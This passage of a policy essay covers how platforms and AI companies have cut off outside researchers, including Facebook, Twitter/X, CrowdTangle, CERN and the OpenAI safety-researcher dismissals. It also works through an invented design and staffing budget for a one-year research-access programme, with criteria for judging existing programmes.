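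The penalty also didn't fit the alleged offence. The suspension didn't stop the data collection Facebook objected to, because the extension kept working. Instead, the team lost two official tools, the ad archive's programming interface and CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts. Flux (2021) quotes the team's statement that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost data they had received through the project, including some who studied vaccine misinformation.

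According to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), which represented the researchers, Facebook acted hours after Edelson told it they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing could be a coincidence, but Facebook had let its own deadline pass eight months earlier without disabling anything.

Facebook had offered the team another dataset on election ads. In a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2021), three senators cited reports that the dataset covered only three months and omitted ads seen by fewer than 100 people. The accounts were still disabled when Edelson testified eight weeks after the suspension.

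### Twitter's new prices

In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that it would end free access to its API on the ninth. CITAP's *Twitter API access fees threaten research* shows that researchers had about a week's notice. Until then, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month for free. *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears* (Dang, 2023) reports that the new plans cost from $100 to $42,000 a month, and that the cheaper ones provided less data than researchers used to get for free.

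Musk said that scammers running automated accounts were abusing the free API. A former employee instead told Dang that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. Twitter was under financial pressure, with US advertising revenue down at least 55% year on year in every month since the takeover. Misuse is a less convincing reason for cutting off academics, because Twitter had verified them before giving them extra access. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the tweets they already had. Neither reason explains this threat, because an old dataset costs the company nothing and can't be used to run automated accounts.

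The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers that September. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 that had stalled, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 that were continuing. About two thirds of these projects had stopped or moved. People who had lost access were probably more likely to answer, so the proportion among all Twitter researchers may have been lower.

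In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) counted publications instead, and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year had grown by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13%. If it had grown by another 25%, there would have been about 44% more studies than there were (1.25/0.87). Growth might have slowed anyway, but the full effect could also be larger, since many of the 2024 studies probably used data from before the change.

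Some teams lost access in the middle of their work. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) reports that, while data collection was still under way, Twitter cut off free academic access and the data field used in the study to identify ads.

### X's lawsuit

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023, after the nonprofit published reports accusing the company of tolerating and profiting from hateful posts. X said CCDH had scraped its site and obtained other data improperly, and blamed the nonprofit for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

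According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, CCDH had accepted X's terms in 2019, which prohibited scraping without consent but did not define scraping. But the judge, Charles Breyer, wrote that X had sued to punish CCDH for its criticism, and that X had "carefully avoided saying" the reports were defamatory, in a passage quoted by YubaNet.

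Breyer dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024 under a California law against meritless lawsuits over free speech, and Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024) reports that he refused to let X file a revised version. X appealed. He dismissed the suit mainly because X sought to recover losses caused by the reports rather than by the scraping, so the ruling doesn't make scraping legal. A platform could still sue a researcher whose software damaged its servers.

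CCDH defended itself for eight months before winning that dismissal, and a small university team might have given up sooner. In the coalition's survey, taken while the case was open, 104 of the 167 researchers said they were concerned about legal action over their data or findings. The survey can't show how much of that concern came from this lawsuit.

### The end of CrowdTangle

Meta gave more notice before closing CrowdTangle. It announced the closure in March 2024 and shut the tool down on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms and that the new Content Library would be better.

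This reason was partly sound. Edelson had complained in 2021 that CrowdTangle did not show how many people had seen a post, and the Content Library does. But Meta could have added those figures to CrowdTangle or run both tools for longer. Meta also limited the Content Library to researchers at universities and nonprofits, so most newsrooms lost a tool they had used to report on the company. The New York Times had reported in 2021 that some Facebook executives disliked the stories journalists wrote using CrowdTangle.

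There is no count of abandoned studies comparable to the one for Twitter. The closure did interrupt the Canadian observatory's collection of Facebook posts, and later access may not fill such a gap. Bekavac and Mayer point out that official research tools tend to omit posts that platforms have removed or that disappeared quickly, so a researcher who returns a year later sees mainly the posts that survived. For a study of misinformation, the missing posts may be the most important.

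### CERN and Russia

Publicly governed laboratories also end access, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the researchers' conduct. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and barred new joint projects. That June, CERN's council announced that it intended to let the laboratory's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse in 2024, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November.

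Several hundred people at Russian institutes lost their access to CERN. Russian physicists who worked for institutes in other countries could stay, and CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation near Moscow. Ukraine objected to that exception.

The decision was hard on scientists who had no say in the war, but they had more than two years to finish analyses or find another employer. The experiment teams could use that time to train others to maintain equipment that Russian groups had looked after. Governments made each decision publicly and had to defend it. An AI company could follow this example when it closes a programme for commercial or political reasons, but not when it suspects that someone is stealing a model.

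### A safe harbour for AI researchers

AI companies can cut researchers off more easily than social media companies can, because anyone can save a public post but only people with an account can see a closed model's answers. Longpre and colleagues proposed their safe harbour in 2024 to keep AI companies from repeating the social media platforms' history. The Knight Institute had asked Facebook for something similar in 2018 and was still asking when Facebook disabled the NYU researchers' accounts.

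The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It gives up claims under the US anti-hacking law, which X also used against CCDH, and under the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. It also waives any terms of service that forbid the research. Researchers must test only the systems the rules cover, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company cannot promise immunity from prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments for clear guidance on prosecution.

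The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. A company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and restores any account it has suspended by mistake. It also promises not to restrict a study because the results might harm its interests. If a university or nonprofit vets the researchers, that institution takes responsibility for any misuse through the access keys it gives them. A company that vets researchers itself should offer an appeal, preferably with independent review.

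Under both parts, protection depends mainly on what researchers do rather than who they are. Even a professor loses protection by stealing user data. This also addresses the objection that criminals would pose as researchers, because the promise covers only conduct that a researcher can later justify.

The need for an appeal is clearest in the technical part. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Much of the other evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do this research, so it leaves out researchers who were too worried to start.

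By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of the proposal:

- OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection from security research to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. It also lets suspended users appeal, but to OpenAI.
- Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbours for security research in 2024, but each reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. Anthropic now considers exemptions from its usage rules case by case.
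- Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against the independent evaluators they give access to after a model's release, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Meta did not sign.

The EU promise comes closest to the full proposal, but it protects only evaluators the company has already accepted, rather than everyone who does careful research. None of these measures includes an appeal to someone outside the company.

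### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also make outside research harder by punishing the employees who help with it. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

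OpenAI's public statements were less specific. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying its investigation confirmed violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

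Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of that incident, and said, "Talking to METR was my job." He said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR.

The other two cases seem different. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from the material he shared and kept his managers informed.

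ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company attributed them to a "breach of trust" but gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is more accurate, and both could be partly right. According to the letter, internal policies on the METR investigation were "being developed in real time". That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the rules were clear, but it also means Korbak may have had no settled permission to rely on.

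The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outside evaluators' access. METR was still among the four embedded assessors that OpenAI named on 16 November, although its first assessment covers a single training run. The effect on other employees is harder to see, because someone who doesn't know why a colleague lost a job for talking to evaluators may tell them less, and the evaluators would not know what they had missed.

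### Terms that would have helped

Better contracts could have prevented much of this damage without forcing any host to keep a dangerous user.

| Term | Where it would have helped | What the host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period of access, with notice of commercial changes | Twitter; to a lesser extent CrowdTangle | Raise prices or close a tool once the period ends |
| Right to finish a running project and keep data already collected | Twitter; CrowdTangle | Limit the amount of new data and require secure storage |
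| Archived versions | Studies of posts or models that later disappear | Keep the archive on its own computers |
| Written grounds, and suspension limited to the problem | NYU | Suspend access immediately in an emergency |
| Outside appeal | NYU | Keep access suspended during the appeal |
| No lawsuits over critical findings | CCDH | Sue for defamation, theft or damage to its systems |
| Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators | OpenAI and METR | Discipline employees who break them |

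The NYU researchers had no contract that covered their extension, and CCDH was not in a research programme. Terms negotiated with approved applicants would have protected neither. A host needs to put protection from lawsuits and unfair suspension in its public terms of service, where it covers everyone, and leave fixed access periods and the right to complete a project to individual agreements.

A host can easily accept fixed periods and notice, because neither has to apply in an emergency. Completion rights are a greater burden, but a limited one. Twitter could have let existing academic projects collect data for another year while it charged new customers. Similarly, an AI developer could keep a model available until the studies that depend on it are finished.

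Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't give outsiders access to old versions. Storing a model is cheap compared with running it, so a host could load an old version for a few weeks a year when researchers need to repeat their experiments. If an old version has a serious security flaw, a host may reasonably refuse to run it on the open internet, but it could let approved researchers use it in an enclave.

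The stated grounds for withdrawing access need more care in AI, because honest safety research often looks like misuse. Suppose 1,000 approved researchers test a model's safeguards and five of them intend harm. If an automated monitor flags all five and 30% of the others, it will flag about 304 people, fewer than 2% of whom intend harm. A flag alone should not be enough to end an approved project, but it can justify a quick check by someone who has read the proposal.

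In a real emergency, such as someone stealing a researcher's password and putting questions about pathogens to a model without safeguards, the company should cut off the account within minutes and explain later. It should suspend only what it needs to, so that a problem with one account doesn't stop a whole team or its work on unrelated data. The explanation should say which rule the researcher broke and what the evidence is. Under this requirement, Facebook would have had to say at the start whether the people it was protecting were users or advertisers.

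Companies have the most reason to resist an outside appeal, because a panel could order them to restore access to someone they distrust. They can accept that risk for ordinary API access, since the researcher could do little that a paying customer could not. For unreleased models or models without safeguards, the panel could make a binding ruling on whether the company had good reason to suspend the researcher, but could not force it to restore access. If the company lost and still refused, it would have to pay for the work it had interrupted and let the researcher say so publicly. The company could still suspend someone it suspected of theft, but suspending a researcher to silence criticism would cost it money and attract attention.

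## A worked design for one year of access

The same few staff work on selection, security, delivery and publication, so a host that offers more of one kind of access can offer less of another. The programme below and all its figures are invented, but the comparisons with named telescopes and companies use real figures.

Suppose an AI company agrees to give outside researchers access during 2028. An independent operator with its own board and director runs the programme, while the company supplies the models, records and computing. Support staff are the scarce resource, because the company could buy more computing but would need months to find and clear people who understand its systems. The operator employs six support staff, who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 9,600 hours in total.

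### Dividing the hours

The operator holds back 10% of the hours, or 960, for urgent work. That would cover two large incident investigations at 400 hours each, with 160 hours left over. The other 8,640 hours go to two kinds of project.

A deep project studies a model's internals, its training or the company's private records, and needs 400 hours of staff support. Staff spend 60 hours on the agreement and accounts, 180 on technical help, 100 on checking results before researchers take them out, and 60 on supervision. A team the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, with six people for four months, would work about 3,800 hours, or roughly ten hours of research for each hour of support. A standard project sends prompts to a fixed version of a model or runs approved code on usage records, and needs 40 hours of support.

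Twelve deep projects take 4,800 hours and 96 standard projects take 3,840, which uses up the 8,640.

The operator receives 90 applications for deep projects and 210 for standard ones. Oversubscription is 7.5 to 1 for deep projects and about 2.2 to 1 for standard ones. Overall, it is 2.8 to 1 if the operator counts applications and 5.1 to 1 if it counts hours. A deep applicant who saw only the 2.8 figure would expect a 36% chance of success, but the actual chance is 13%.

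The board fixes the split of hours before the call and publishes it, because dividing hours in proportion to requests, as Webb does among its panels, would reward a field for asking for more. Proportional division would, however, make the odds more equal. Deep applicants asked for 81% of the hours requested, so they would get 17 projects and standard applicants would get 46, with oversubscription of about 5 to 1 for both.

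### What another deep project costs

Each extra deep project displaces ten standard ones. Accepting a thirteenth deep project would raise deep applicants' chances from 13% to 14% and lower standard applicants' chances from 46% to 41%. If the programme dropped deep projects, it could accept all 210 standard applicants and still have 240 hours left.

If the board changes the split of hours in later years, it should probably favour deep projects. Many standard applicants could do at least part of their work through an ordinary paid account, while deep applicants have no such alternative. A director who wants to report a large number of users will still be tempted to move hours to standard projects, because deep projects take 56% of the hours and make up only 11% of the awards.

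The 400-hour estimate matters as much as the split. The table shows what happens if deep projects need more or less support than expected.

| Support hours per deep project | Standard projects, if the operator keeps 12 deep ones | Deep projects, if it keeps 96 standard ones |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 126 (1.7 applicants per place) | 16 (5.6 applicants per place) |
| 400 | 96 (2.2) | 12 (7.5) |
| 500 | 66 (3.2) | 9 (10) |
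| 600 | 36 (5.8) | 8 (11.3) |

An underestimate does more damage after the awards have been made. If all 12 deep projects need 500 hours, the operator will be 1,200 hours short, which is more than the whole emergency reserve could cover. So the operator confirms ten deep awards at first and makes the last two conditional on how many hours the early projects use. If those ten projects need 500 hours each and all 96 standard projects go ahead, the operator will be only 200 hours short.

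The invented programme's panel must accept or reject each proposal as it stands, so it can't fit in 16 deep projects by cutting each to 300 hours. STScI's *JWST Proposal Selection Procedures* sets the same rule for Webb, where reviewers can't trim a proposal's hours or targets. If the panel could make cuts, applicants would expect them and ask for more than they needed, and honest applicants would end up with too little support to finish.

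Whoever estimates a project's hours can block it by setting the estimate too high. If the company could declare that an unwelcome study needed 1,200 hours, the study would have to be as valuable as three ordinary deep projects. The operator's own staff therefore estimate the hours from the anonymous proposal, and the operator later publishes the planned and actual hours for every project.

Some time can be saved without taking anything away from the researchers. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates, so that nobody has to draft each agreement from scratch. If a template saved 20 hours on each deep project, the total of 240 hours would be enough for six more standard projects.

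### Finding the reviewers

Each application gets five reviews, the number STScI uses for Webb's smallest observing projects. That makes 1,500 reviews, so 150 reviewers would do ten each, the load ALMA gives its reviewers. At two hours per review, they would work 3,000 hours in total, nearly a third of the support staff's annual hours. The support budget doesn't include any of this time.

The operator needs to recruit only 45 of the 150 reviewers. The 210 standard teams can cover 1,050 reviews if each team reviews five other standard applications. The 45 independent reviewers, working under confidentiality agreements, do the 450 reviews of deep applications. Nine of them then meet as a panel to discuss the best 30 deep applications and rank 24, twice the number of places.

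Ten reviews of each deep application would give a more reliable ranking, but would require 90 independent reviewers and expose sensitive plans to twice as many people. Five seems enough, since the panel discusses the strongest applications anyway.

Webb's reviewers give each project three equally weighted grades, one for its value within its specialty, one for its value to other fields, and one for its suitability and feasibility. The invented programme uses the same grades, and for the third, reviewers also consider whether a public model or a lower level of access would be enough. Projects that need little support still have to rank above the cut-off. STScI applies this rule to studies of archived data because they use other resources even though they need no observing time. Similarly, a project that needs only saved transcripts may produce hundreds of tables for staff to check.

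### The calendar

Webb's fifth round took 11 months from the call to the scheduled start of observations. The invented programme takes a little over seven, mainly because applicants get six weeks instead of 11 and reviewers get one month instead of two.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2027 | Two outside teams each complete a small analysis of a sample of the real material | The director, who postpones the call if either team fails |
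| 1 June | The operator publishes the call, the contract, the sample's format and its known gaps | The board, which fixes the split between deep and standard projects |
| 15 July | Applications close, and staff check length and anonymity | The director's office |
| August | Reviewers grade the applications without seeing names | The reviewers |
| Mid-September | The panel ranks the deep applications, and reviewers' average grades rank the standard ones | The director, who must explain in writing any departure from the ranking |
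| 20 September to 15 October | Security staff check the finalists' identities and safeguards, and the finalists ask their universities for approval | Security staff; if the company objects on a ground listed in the contract, the board rules |
| 18 October | The operator announces the awards and a waiting list | The director |
| By 10 December | All parties sign the agreement | The company, the operator and the researcher's university |
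| 10 January or 3 July 2028 | Researchers run the validation file and start work | The researchers, who confirm that the company has delivered what it promised |
| Within 60 days of a project's end | Researchers send the company a draft, and it has ten working days to request redactions | The researchers decide what to write; the board rules on disputed redactions |
| Within 90 days of a project's end | Researchers publish the report, with the data and code that they can release | The researchers |

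Half the projects start in January and half in July. Each batch needs 4,320 hours of support, which six people can provide in half a year after setting aside the reserve. If every project started in January, the staff would have to set up 108 projects at once and later check most of their results in the same few weeks.

The two start dates also help when universities are slow to give approval. Finalists have nearly 12 weeks to get it, but Lavinda was still waiting for hers when she published. A January team without a signature can swap places with a July team that is ready, so the support hours aren't wasted. The award runs for its full planned length, starting from the day of first use.

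Seven months is still a long time in AI, and nobody can predict in June 2027 which model will matter most in 2028. Applicants therefore propose a method and the kind of model they need, and the agreement names the exact version shortly before they start. For an incident that can't wait, the director can award reserve hours within a week and publish the reason afterwards. If half the reserve remains on 1 October, the director gives those 480 hours to the next 12 standard projects on the waiting list, provided they can finish by December.

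When a report appears, the company should have to answer it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the company make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. The programme gives the company 30 days to do this. Researchers don't wait for the answer before they publish, because otherwise a company could delay a report by not replying.

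The last reports will appear by the end of March 2029, two years after the first sample test. The operator will have chosen the 2029 projects by then, without knowing what many of the 2028 projects found.

A one-year award is too short for some studies that need to follow several generations of a model. Webb promises some teams time in later rounds. In its fifth round, 10 of the 109 proposals that asked for future time succeeded, and they took 138 hours of the following round, less than 2% of that round's total. The same arrangement would take up a larger share of a small programme. If two of the 12 deep teams continue into 2029, only ten places remain for newcomers, and if 90 new teams apply, there will be 9 applicants per place instead of 7.5. The board should accept this reduction in places for a few projects, after checking that each is making progress. Adan and colleagues found that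 all 12 African evaluation projects they studied depended on resources that ended with the project, which makes it hard to retest a model after an update.

### Judging an existing programme

Outsiders can often learn a lot from a programme's public documents. For example, OpenAI may take up to four weeks after each quarterly review to deliver research credits, so a researcher who just misses one review may wait about four months to start. OpenAI does not extend or renew the credits, so a study that takes more than a year needs other funding. But the programme's description does not give the number of applications or awards, so applicants cannot work out their chances.

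Adan and colleagues turn each question in their framework into a condition that anyone can check against the public record. A missing document is a reason to ask the host before concluding that the programme has failed. In Lavinda's sample, for instance, five to seven of the ten programmes did not state who was liable for how people used the access.

The questions below apply to credits, data access and embedded evaluation alike.

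| Question | Document or number that would answer it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers get what their question requires? | A list of model versions, records and tools, with the dates when each will be available | The host promises "access" without naming any of them |
| Who can overturn a refusal? | The selection criteria and the appeal procedure | The people who refused the application also hear the appeal |
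| What are an applicant's chances? | Applications, awards and hours or credits requested, for each size of project | The host publishes only the number of awards |
| Can the host support the projects it accepts? | Planned and actual support hours per project | Awards rise while the number of support staff stays the same |
| Has anyone outside the host tried the system? | A report on the sample test, and a validation file | The first outside users are the award winners |
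| Do researchers use what they were awarded? | The share of all awards in use after 30, 90 and 180 days | The host counts seats or credits as if they were users |
| What can the host remove from a report? | The redaction clause, and the number of redactions requested and made | The clause covers any "non-public information" and has no time limit |
| When can the host end access? | The suspension clause, and a count of suspensions and appeals | The host can stop a project at its "sole discretion" |
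| Who is responsible for people who join a team later? | The liability clause | The host, the university and the lead researcher each assume that it is someone else |
| Can others repeat or continue the work? | The renewal terms, and the date until which the host will keep the model available | Access to the model ends before the report comes out |
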